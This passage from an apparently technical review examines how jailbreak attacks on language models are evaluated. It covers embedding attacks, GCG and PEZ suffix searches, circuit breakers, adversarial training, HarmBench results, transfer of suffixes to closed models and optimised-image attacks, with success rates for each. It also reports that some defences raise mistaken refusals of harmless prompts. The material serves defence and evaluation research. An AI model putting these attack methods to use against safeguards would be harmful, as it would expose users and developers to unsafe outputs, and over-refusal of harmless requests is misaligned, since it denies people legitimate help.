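All three models are equally vulnerable, because each has an input with zero loss, but the evaluator would record one success and two failures. A learning rate of 0.1 would work as well on the model with $c = 0.1$ as 0.001 does on the model with $c = 10$, while the model with $c = 3{,}000$ needs a rate below about 0.0007. The same failure can occur with a real language model, although its loss is far more complicated. Training a defence into a model changes how the loss responds to the input, so a learning rate that worked before may no longer work.

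The sign rule described earlier makes each update independent of the gradient's size, but it still needs a suitable step size. The starting point also matters, because a complicated loss has many local minima and gradient descent usually settles in one near where it began. Zou and colleagues found that the row of x's was a good starting point, but a start that leads to a good minimum on one model can lead to a poor one on another.

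*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) measured how much such settings matter by running embedding attacks in six configurations against several defences, including circuit breakers and RepBend, which also alters internal representations. One configuration succeeded on 2% of requests against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend. Another succeeded on 12% against circuit breakers and 2% against RepBend. The choice of configuration can therefore change which of the two defences looks better.

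The paper also proposes its own defence, against which none of the six attack configurations had a success rate above 2%. That is better evidence than a single run, but it still calls for some caution, because the paper's two rates for circuit breakers, 2% and 12%, are far below the 51.7% and 57.2% that Schwinn and Geisler reached before they sampled extra responses. The paper counts successes with StrongREJECT, which may explain some of the gap. It is also possible that none of the six configurations was a strong attack on these defences.

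### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had encountered a similar problem with image classifiers years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all supposedly able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradients that are missing, misleading or too unstable for an attacker to use. Inputs that fooled the classifiers still existed, and the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

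One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeded. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves that row unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixel. The developers' own attack only reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the real encoding but computed the gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% with the same limit on how far each pixel could change.

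Circuit breakers don't seem to hide gradients in this way, since another gradient-based attack worked without any such substitution. The original attack was more likely a poor fit. But several warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues also apply here. One is that an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on its changes. The original embedding attack fell far short of 100% on the defended models. It had also reached only 80.4% on undefended Llama 3, so there was reason to suspect the attack before anyone added a defence.

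Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does better than a gradient-based one. On the defended Mistral model, PAIR, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 23.3% of requests, while the gradient-based embedding attack succeeded on 15.7%. This comparison is only suggestive, because PAIR rewrites the whole request while the embedding attack leaves it intact and adds vectors to it. On the defended Llama 3 model, the embedding attack did slightly better than PAIR.

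The 100% rule is also less certain for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker with no limits can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so every useful classifier must eventually change its answer. But a language model may lack the knowledge to give a harmful answer, whatever its input. Schwinn and Geisler still consider unrestricted embedding attacks a useful sanity check. A success rate well below 100% is a reason to improve the attack before crediting the defence.

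Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposed defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The circuit-breaker re-test was mild by this standard, since none of its three changes exploited anything specific to circuit breakers. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying several attacks and taking the best result for each input. If one attack succeeds on requests 1 to 50 and another on requests 51 to 100, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100.

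Deciding whether a defence is secure requires knowing whether any feasible attack succeeds, and Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computation. A comparison between two models does need a limit, because both should be attacked with the same amount of computation. Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate is good evidence against a claim of security, but it doesn't measure how much harder the defence made the attack.

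### What the defence may still achieve

Schwinn and Geisler accept that embedding attacks are "unrealistically strong" as a threat to closed models, and Zou and colleagues use the same phrase in the caption to their results. The re-test did not affect the results for text attacks, including the fall in GCG's success rate on Mistral from 88.7% to 11.2%. Circuit breakers could therefore still make a closed model harder to jailbreak.

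Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later re-evaluated 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A text attack against circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so circuit breakers may still stop people who put in less effort.

An online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post about an independent test from July 2024, concerned the same distinction. The testers had found a working target string on their fourth try. A critic objected that they had tuned and tested the attack on the same single request. The critic thought a defence that forced attackers to make four times as many runs per success would be a very strong result. Another participant replied that individual failures matter when the aim is to measure the worst case. The testers themselves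 called the defence a major step forward.

They also found that circuit breakers increased mistaken refusals much more than the original tests had shown. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts designed to trigger such refusals, the share refused rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 on ordinary conversations. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model more readily refusing prompts that contain suspicious words.

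Zou and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to the re-test. The final conference version of their paper still gives 15.7% and 9.6% for the embedding attack. *Revisiting JBShield*, by other researchers, treats the re-test's result as part of the standard that new defences of this type have to meet.

Circuit breakers are also still a common baseline, though not always in the version that Schwinn and Geisler attacked. *AnchorRep* (2026), which tests defences against attacks developed on other models, retrained circuit breakers from scratch, partly because the public version scored suspiciously well on a test of conversational ability. The retrained version alters layers 18 to 30, whereas the 2024 version targeted layers 10 and 20. Two papers that report results for "circuit breakers" on Llama 3 may therefore have tested different weights.

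## How attack strength depends on each model's embeddings

If an attack succeeds on every request, researchers can't use it to rank models or defences by how well they resist it. They have to weaken the attack first, either by letting it change fewer of the numbers in the embeddings or by limiting how far those numbers move. The same numerical limit can be much tighter for one model than for another, because models store their embeddings at different scales.

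### Why success rates near 100% hide differences

Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. A simple model shows how it works. Let $a$ be the strength of the attack and $r$ the resistance of the model, and suppose the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-r)}}$$

Take two invented models, one with $r = 0$ and a more resistant one with $r = 1$.

| Attack strength $a$ | Success, $r = 0$ | Success, $r = 1$ | Gap in points |
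|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |

The second model has the same advantage in all three rows, but it would be visible only in the middle row. With 100 test requests, the gap in the last row is about one request, which chance could easily reverse.

Easley and Farquhar's results fell at both ends of this scale. When they tried a standard set of text attacks on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, GCG succeeded about 2% of the time, attacks that paraphrase the request about 4%, and most others hardly ever. Their embedding attack had the opposite problem when unrestricted, because it almost always succeeded against every defence they tested.

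### Giving the attacker part of each vector

Easley and Farquhar tested their own defence, LIRA, which trains a model to represent harmful instructions internally as if they were harmless. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates this training with rounds in which the model's early layers learn to get around it. They compared both with circuit breakers, with the released models' safety training, and with gradient difference, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely and harmless ones more likely.

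This attack changes the vectors of the request itself, unlike the 2024 attack by Schwinn and colleagues. It runs for 500 steps and targets the first 16 tokens of a harmful response. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judges the reply.

The attack has two restrictions. The first limits how many numbers the attacker may change in each embedding vector. Each embedding in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 3,584 numbers, so an attacker limited to 1/32 of them (3.125%) can change 112, at the same positions in every vector. The second restriction is a threshold on the gradient, and the attack treats any gradient entry smaller than the threshold as zero.

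The table gives success rates in percent when the attacker controls every number but the gradient threshold still applies.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 86.9 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 89.8 | 93.9 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 18.1 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 9.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

The first three rows for Gemma 2 9B are within two points of each other, so the attack can't distinguish between those defences on that model. Circuit breakers look much better than gradient difference on the smaller Gemma model but slightly worse on Llama.

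Easley and Farquhar also varied how much of each vector the attacker controlled, from 1/32 to all of it. On Gemma 2 9B, the attack succeeded more often against the first three defences with 1/32 control than against AdLIRA with full control. Reducing control to 1/32 must therefore have left the success rate on the released model above 49.2%, a drop of less than half from the rate with full control.

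The number of dimensions helps explain this. A request of 20 tokens gives the attacker 71,680 numbers to adjust on this model, and 1/32 of that is still 2,240. If the loss is roughly linear over small changes, an attacker with 1/32 of the numbers has to move each one about 32 times as far to get the same effect. But the total distance the vectors move grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, because fewer numbers are changing.

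The gradient threshold matters more. Easley and Farquhar call it "essential" because without it embedding attacks nearly always succeed against all the defences. They set it at 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.00001 for Gemma 2 2B, and give no value for Llama. The fivefold difference may partly explain why the smaller Gemma model looks so much more robust, so the table is a poor guide to differences between models.

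The threshold also complicates comparisons between defences on the same model. If a defence makes gradients smaller, more of them fall below the threshold and the attack weakens, even if harmful answers are no harder to reach. A real attacker has no reason to ignore small gradients, so AdLIRA's 49.2% is not an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, although Easley and Farquhar designed the attack to provide one. Other evidence still supports AdLIRA, which cut the success rate of a strengthened text attack on Gemma 2 9B from 57.1% to 1.5%.

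### Limiting how far the vectors move

The older way to limit an attack, which comes from research on image classifiers, is to bound the size of the change. For language models, that means a bound on how far each token's vector may move. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th vector, the attack has to satisfy

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where the left-hand side is the length of the change.

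When changes to an image are kept within a small bound, a person wouldn't notice them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for testing jailbreaks, argues that language models have no natural equivalent of this bound, because their inputs are sequences of tokens and a realistic attacker can write almost any prompt. A bound on embeddings therefore doesn't describe a real attacker, but it can still be useful in training.

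In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues used bounded embedding attacks to train models to resist text attacks. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to respond safely to the attacks. Their algorithm, CAT, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\right]$$

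Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to an answer, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat{y}$ is a harmful answer. The change $\delta$ comes from a 10-step attack that makes $\hat{y}$ as likely as possible within the bound. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that attack. The last term uses ordinary conversations, $x_u$ and $y_u$, to keep the model useful.

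Embedding attacks take little enough computation to be practical during training. An earlier method called R2D2 used GCG to find text attacks during training, which took about 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, compared with 20 for CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ relative to the average length of each model's token embeddings. A value of 0.05 lets each vector move by up to 5% of that average. This adjusts for scale, since a model with vectors 50 times as long gets a bound 50 times as large. But they didn't use the same percentage for every model. The table shows the success rates of three text attacks before and after CAT, on 40 requests from HarmBench. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts through repeated selection.

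| Model | Bound | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10% or 30% | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10% or 30% | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 7.5% | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The paper gives the bound for Gemma and Phi-3 as 10% in its text and 30% in its list of settings. It also attributes the Zephyr result to an algorithm other than CAT in one table, but the text and settings both indicate CAT.

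CAT helped against GCG on every model, but its effect on PAIR varied widely. The effect differed sharply between Mistral and Zephyr, even though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral 7B base model. Zephyr's bound was 50% larger than Mistral's, which may have helped, but the two models had also had different instruction training before CAT. With 40 requests, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

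A model can also have a lower attack success rate because it refuses too much. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%. The other models in the table still answered at least 95%.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked that the improvement came from the attacks used in training. They used a second algorithm, CAPO, which rewards the model for preferring the refusal by a set margin and needs no ordinary conversations in its training data. On Gemma, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%. Similar training without attacks lowered it by only 2.5 points.

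Xhonneux and colleagues report that a larger bound $\epsilon$ made Gemma more robust but less capable. An appendix gives the opposite trend, with general knowledge improving and robustness falling as $\epsilon$ grows, but this looks like a mistake. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) supports the main text's finding on robustness. It proves, for a simplified type of model, that a larger bound during training gives a stronger guarantee against attacks on the original input.

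A model's resistance to bounded embedding attacks may predict its resistance to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses of the two kinds of attack, with a $p$-value of 0.0075. Those figures imply only four data points, all from versions of Gemma, so the result is weak evidence for comparisons between model families. Later work has not relied on embedding attacks alone. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a method that adds some text attacks to the training at a similar running time.

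When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound, the attack's loss fell to zero on all their models, with or without adversarial training. With a bound, the adversarially trained models resisted better, even though their bound was at least as loose. They faced the bound used in their training, which was never below 5%, while the original models faced a bound of 5%.

### One step size at two scales

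The 2024 attack's settings limit how far it can change an embedding, even though it has no explicit bound. Each step moves every number in the embedding by 0.001, so in 200 steps a number can move by at most 0.2. The effect of this limit depends on the size of the numbers in the model's embeddings.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the embeddings of a reasoning model based on Llama. A change of 0.2 is ten standard deviations for that model, but only a fifth of one for a model whose embeddings have a standard deviation of 1.

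Gemma is an example of the larger scale. It multiplies each token's embedding vector by the square root of the number of entries in the vector, as shown in the code of rlx-gemma, an independent implementation. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default of 3,072 entries for the first Gemma, which makes the multiplier about 55. The same page lists a default standard deviation of 0.02 for the weights at the start of training. If the trained embeddings stayed near that value, their standard deviation after multiplication would be about 1.1.

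A measurement by Easley and Farquhar fits this estimate. They compared the embeddings of different tokens in Gemma 2 9B, one number at a time, and found that only 1% of the differences were smaller than 0.025. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.4.

The strength of an attack on Gemma therefore depends on where the attacker's vectors enter the model. If they enter after the multiplication, a step of 0.001 is tiny compared with Gemma's embeddings. If they enter before it, the model multiplies each step by 55 as well, and the attack is about as strong relative to the embeddings as it is on Llama. Two groups could report the same step size on the same Gemma model but run attacks of very different strength.

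Normalisation inside the model doesn't remove the problem. The code of EasyDeL, another independent implementation, shows that Gemma divides each vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by its root mean square,

$$\operatorname{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

before applying learned multipliers. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Making a whole vector 50 times as long would leave the normalised result almost unchanged. But an attack adds to the vector, and what survives normalisation is the size of the addition relative to the original. Suppose every number moves by 0.2, at right angles to the original vector overall. A vector with a standard deviation of 0.02 would turn by 84 degrees and lose nearly all trace of the original token. One with a standard deviation of 1 would turn by 11 degrees.

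Even with normalisation, a vector's original length affects how much each layer can change it, because in models of this kind each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

If we copy a model, multiply the copy's embeddings by 50, and have the copy divide its input by 50 before doing anything else, the two models will give identical answers to every prompt. They differ only in the scale of their embeddings, so comparing them isolates the effect of scale. The table shows how common attack settings would affect the copy.

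| Setting kept the same | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|
| Signed steps of fixed size | Each step is 50 times smaller relative to the embeddings |
| Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate | Each step is 2,500 times smaller relative to the embeddings |
| Threshold on the gradient | Equivalent to a threshold 50 times higher |
| Fixed bound on distance | 50 times tighter relative to the embeddings |
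| Bound relative to average embedding length | No change |
| Share of each vector controlled | No change |

Plain gradient descent does worst because the gradient on the copy is 50 times smaller and the vector must move 50 times as far. This is one way a learning rate that suits one model can fail on another.

### How much can scale explain?

Embedding scale can't explain the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna in the 2024 study, because the two models share their pretrained embeddings and fine-tuning is unlikely to have changed the scale much. Scale could matter for comparisons between families, such as Llama and Gemma.

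One result counts against the simplest version of that idea, in which the attack fails on Gemma because 0.2 isn't far enough. Easley and Farquhar compared the original vectors with those from successful unrestricted attacks and found that neither length nor direction had changed much. The cosine between old and new vectors was very close to 1. They had considered limiting the attack by length or direction, but decided against it because of these small changes.

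With a standard deviation of 1.4, moving every number by 0.2 gives a cosine of about 0.99. If "very close to 1" means something like 0.99, the 2024 settings would therefore allow changes roughly as large as those that succeeded. Distance alone probably wouldn't stop an attacker who can alter every vector in the request.

The speed of the attack might explain why it succeeds on some models and fails on others. With a step size of 0.001, an attack on embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02 reaches a cosine of 0.99 in about three steps. If the standard deviation is 1.4, it needs about 200 steps, which is the whole run. The attack on Llama would have nearly all its steps left to refine the result, while the attack on Gemma would have almost none.

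The 2024 attack may also need to move its vectors further from ordinary tokens, because it works only through the vectors it adds. There is weak evidence for this in the 2025 paper on reasoning models, where the attack used a single added vector to keep a model reasoning without end. The optimisation still converged even with added random noise ten times as large as the spread of the model's embeddings. A vector that still works under so much noise is probably far from ordinary tokens. That attack had a different goal, though, so its vectors may not behave like those that break refusals.

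No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of embedding scale. Researchers could test it directly with rescaled copies of one model, like the copy in the thought experiment, which are easy to build. They could attack copies with embeddings 10 or 50 times as large, keeping the step size at 0.001. Because the copies answer every prompt identically, any difference in attack success would come from scale alone.

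Researchers could attack Llama, Gemma and other families twice, once with the same absolute step and once with a step equal to the same fraction of the standard deviation of each model's embeddings. If the gaps between families shrank in the second run, scale would account for at least part of them. The attack would need to be weak enough to keep success rates well below 100%, for example by using fewer steps or changing a smaller share of each vector. Recording the loss at each step would also show whether it was still falling when a failed attack stopped.

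## What changes when the attack must be turned back into text

To send an embedding attack through a text interface, an attacker has to replace each optimised vector with a real token. This step, called projection, often makes the attack fail.

### Why projection fails

The simplest projection takes each optimised vector $v_i$ and picks the token with the nearest embedding:

$$t_i^* = \arg\min_{t \in V} \|v_i - g(t)\|_2$$

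Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $g(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$. An ordinary embedding attack doesn't steer the vectors towards real tokens, so the best vector usually lies between them. Moving it to a token raises the loss by an amount that depends on the direction of the move as well as its length. Suppose the loss is $100x^2 + y^2$, with its minimum at (0, 0), and the only two tokens lie at (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). Nearest-token projection picks the first token because it is four times closer to the minimum, even though its loss is 25 and the second token's is 4.

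Projection can also fail when the attack has hardly moved the vectors, because the nearest token is then the original one and projection restores the original prompt. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found this in work unrelated to jailbreaks, where perturbations substantially changed the continuous representations but not the recovered tokens. Easley and Farquhar's successful unrestricted attacks barely moved the request's vectors, so projection would probably restore the original prompt there too, and the success rate would be the same as with no attack.

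In their 2025 paper on reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on their Llama-based model. They optimised a single vector twice, with different random seeds, and followed the straight line between the two results:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\,e_2$$

The loss was low at both ends of the line and fairly low close to them, so a small displacement of either vector raised it only a little. Projecting every point on the line to its nearest token made the loss high everywhere, including at the ends. Projection evidently moved the vectors too far for the loss to stay low.

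Two remedies failed. Adding random noise during optimisation, so that the vector could be moved further without raising the loss, left the loss after projection high at every noise level. Projecting every 300 steps didn't help, because the loss came back down after each projection and then jumped at the next. These tests used only 10 problems, and the attack did not involve refusals. They also don't prove that no token would have worked, since the nearest token need not be the best one.

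### Searching among real tokens

Attackers can avoid one large projection at the end by considering real tokens during the search. Four methods from before 2024 do this in different ways. Each is a search for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the request, that makes an affirmative target string more likely.

- PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), keeps a set of continuous vectors but projects them onto real tokens before calculating each gradient. It uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors, and projects once more at the end.
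- GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent.
- UAT uses the gradient to estimate which replacement for each token would lower the loss most.
- GCG also uses the gradient to suggest replacements, but tests them before choosing one.

GCG comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced AdvBench. The gradient gives an estimate of what happens to the loss when token $t$ replaces the current token $x_i$:

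$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_{g(x_i)} \mathcal{L} \cdot \left(g(t) - g(x_i)\right)$$

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so GCG uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, computes the actual loss for each swap, and keeps the best. The suffix consists of real tokens at every step, so it doesn't need to be projected back into text.

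Zou and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ, GBDA and AutoPrompt, which is similar to GCG but considers only one suffix position at each step. For each of 100 AdvBench requests, they ran every method for 500 steps to optimize a separate 20-token suffix.

| Method | Vicuna 7B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4 | 0 |
| PEZ | 11 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 95 | 45 |
| GCG | 99 | 56 |

All four methods searched the same set of possible prompts. PEZ succeeded on 11% of requests on Vicuna, but GCG found a working suffix for nearly all of the other 89 requests, so PEZ mostly failed because it missed suffixes that existed.

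Some of GCG's lead may come from extra computation. It tested 512 candidate prompts at each step, or 256,000 over the whole run, while PEZ and GBDA each optimised 16 sequences in parallel, or about 8,000 evaluations. AutoPrompt also tested 512 candidates per step, so GCG's 11-point lead over it on Llama 2 is a fairer measure of what GCG's design adds.

GCG also misses suffixes that would work. On Llama 2, one universal suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84 of 100 new ones, while suffixes optimised for a single request succeeded on 56 of 100. A suffix for a single request only has to work on that request, so a perfect search should have done at least as well as the universal suffix. The two sets of requests were different, but the search probably missed a working suffix in many of the 44 failures.

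### HarmBench's comparison across models

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran these methods on a much larger set of models. It covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences, with the same requests, classifier and reply length throughout. The models, from 2023 or early 2024, are now several generations old, but few studies from that time tested so many under one protocol.

PEZ, GBDA and UAT are text attacks because they end in real tokens. They are easy to mistake for embedding attacks because they use gradients with respect to embeddings or relaxed tokens. The table gives success rates in percent on the 320 text requests in HarmBench's test set.

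| Model | No attack | PEZ | GBDA | UAT | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 39.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 23.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 65.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B (chat) | 45.9 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 69.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.8 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 69.4 |
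| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.4 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 62.2 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.4 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
| Koala 13B | 27.2 | 46.2 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 62.2 |

A quarter of these requests are for copyrighted text, and an attack succeeds on them only if the model reproduces the text. Models rarely do, so even a very strong attack scores little more than 75% overall. On the standard requests alone, GCG reached 89.9% on the smaller Vicuna, 85.5% on Mistral and 32.1% on the smallest Llama 2.

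PEZ's success rates on different models mostly reflect how often each model complies with a plain request, rather than how well it resists the attack. PEZ succeeds at rates of 1.8% on Llama 2 7B, 19.1% on Vicuna 7B and 50.7% on Mistral, while the rates with no attack are 0.6%, 23.8% and 45.9%. Across the 19 open models on which Mazeika and colleagues ran PEZ, it averages 28.8% and the plain request averages 29.5%.

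All three methods clearly beat the plain request on Koala and Baichuan 2, and on Mistral they added 11 to 16 points when only the standard requests are counted. Their weakness therefore depends partly on which attack is used on which model, as it did for embedding attacks.

GCG's rates should also be compared with the no-attack column. GCG's rate is slightly higher on Mistral than on Vicuna 7B, but the attack added 42 points on Vicuna and only 23 on Mistral. On Zephyr it added less than 2.

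### Model family and model size

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and size within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Attack success rates were stable within each family but varied widely between families. The researchers concluded that training data and procedures affect robustness far more than size does.

GCG's results fit this well. Its success rates on the three Llama 2 models are within 9 percentage points of one another, although the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and its rates on the two Vicuna models are almost identical. UAT on Baichuan 2 is an exception, with a success rate of 28.7% on the smaller model and 50.3% on the larger. Lin and colleagues' added space on Vicuna was another exception.

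GCG succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama 2's chat version, although both started from the same pretrained model. The gap was larger between two models that started from the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG's success rate was 69.4% on Zephyr and 6.3% on the model made with R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues' method of training against GCG.

GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, and it did worse than the plain request, which succeeded 15.0% of the time. PAIR succeeded 47.8% of the time. The defence worked well against the kind of search used in its training, but GCG's low success rate was a poor predictor of how well other text attacks would do.

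### When real tokens are still not text

GCG's suffix can fail even though it consists of real tokens. The search works with token IDs, but a user of a hosted model sends a string, which the tokenizer splits again. If the search finds the token "un" followed by "lock", and the vocabulary also contains "unlock", the tokenizer may produce that single token instead. The model then receives a different sequence from the one the attacker optimised.

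According to *AdversariaLLM*, HarmBench and the original GCG code check whether a suffix survives conversion to text and back, but they convert the suffix on its own. That misses token merges at the edges of the suffix, where it meets the request or the surrounding template. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs, its check ruled out 2% more candidates than the older one, and the problem affected 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check could not be produced by typing. Those candidates may still work for someone who runs the model and can feed it tokens directly.

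These corrections and template fixes together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The paper illustrates the effect with GCG on Llama 2, so HarmBench's 31.9% success rate for that model may be too low.

*AdversariaLLM* has since filled several other gaps in HarmBench by adding embedding attacks, a record of the attack budget and a test for excessive refusals. It also labels every attack as discrete, continuous or hybrid. It keeps HarmBench's requests and classifier as options, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark. The requests and classifier remain useful, but the 2024 success rates are best read as a record of how those models and that code performed at the time.

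### Different attackers, different risks

On Llama 2 7B, the text attacks PEZ and GCG succeeded on 1.8% and 31.9% of HarmBench's requests, respectively. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack reached 100% on the same model, with requests and a classifier from the same benchmark. The gap exists partly because the embedding attack had 20 chances per request, and otherwise because an attacker who can supply any vector has more freedom.

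The 100% therefore doesn't measure the risk from someone typing into a chat window. That attacker needs a string, and a success in embedding space is no evidence that a suitable string exists or that anyone could find it. PEZ's 1.8% doesn't show that Llama 2 resists continuous attacks either, though an evaluator who optimised vectors, projected them and reported only the final score could easily have concluded that it does. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based text attacks "brittle" because of this conversion to tokens, so a failure may be due more to the conversion than to the model.

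An attacker can also reuse a text suffix on other models, which isn't possible with embedding vectors. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them to closed models from 2023. They counted an attack as successful if at least one suffix worked for a request, and the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. An attacker with the weights of an open model can therefore threaten a closed one, but only with attacks that still work as text.

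The division is less clear for models that accept images, because an attacker can optimise an image's pixels by gradient descent and submit the image through the normal interface. Pixel values must be rounded, but each colour typically has 256 levels of brightness, so rounding changes very little. When Mazeika and colleagues optimised a blank image to accompany HarmBench's text requests, the attack succeeded on 66.0% of them for LLaVA 1.5, whose language component is Vicuna 13B. On all 400 text requests, GCG reached 67.0% on Vicuna 13B itself and PEZ reached 15.8%. LLaVA's extra training may have weakened its refusals, and the study doesn't report how often it complies with these requests without an attack. Still, the result suggests that a continuous attack can be practical when the interface accepts nearly continuous input.

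These attacks make different demands on the attacker:

| Attack | Access needed to find it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | The model's weights | Direct control of the model's input vectors |
| PEZ, GBDA, UAT, GCG | The weights of the target or another model | An interface that accepts text |
| Optimised image | The model's weights | An interface that accepts images |
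| PAIR | An interface that accepts text | The same interface |

A results table that mixes text attacks with embedding attacks can mislead even if every figure is correct. Suppose text attacks succeed on 10% of requests to Model X and 40% of requests to Model Y, while embedding attacks succeed on 90% and 50%. If an evaluator averages one attack of each kind, X scores 50% and Y scores 45%, so Y looks safer. If the evaluator averages four text attacks and one embedding attack with the same success rates, X scores 26% and Y scores 42%, so X looks safer. On these figures, a company that offers a model only through a text interface should choose X, whatever the average. If the company plans to release the weights, embedding attacks matter too, and Y resists those better.

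## How templates, tokens and target strings create false differences

Two groups can run the same attack on the same model and report different success rates because the code around the attack differs. Some coding errors affect one model family but not another, so an apparent difference between models can come from the software.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They used GCG, which searches among real tokens, so their results are for a discrete attack, not an embedding attack.

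### Six set-ups of one attack

The first experiment attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and 250 steps per request. Beyer's group judged the model's reply at every step and counted cumulative success. They varied three things:

- The chat template is the fixed text and control tokens that a model expects around each message. It can include a system prompt, which is a general instruction placed before the user's message.
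- The token filter rejects candidate suffixes that a user couldn't type.
- Numerical precision is the format in which the software stores the model's weights. BF16 uses 16 bits for each weight, and int8 uses 8.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | BF16 | 77 |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | BF16 | 85 |
| Meta's recommended template | From the standard GCG code | BF16 | 78 |
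| Meta's recommended template | Non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 73 |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | int8 | 71 |
| No system prompt | Strict | BF16 | 47 |

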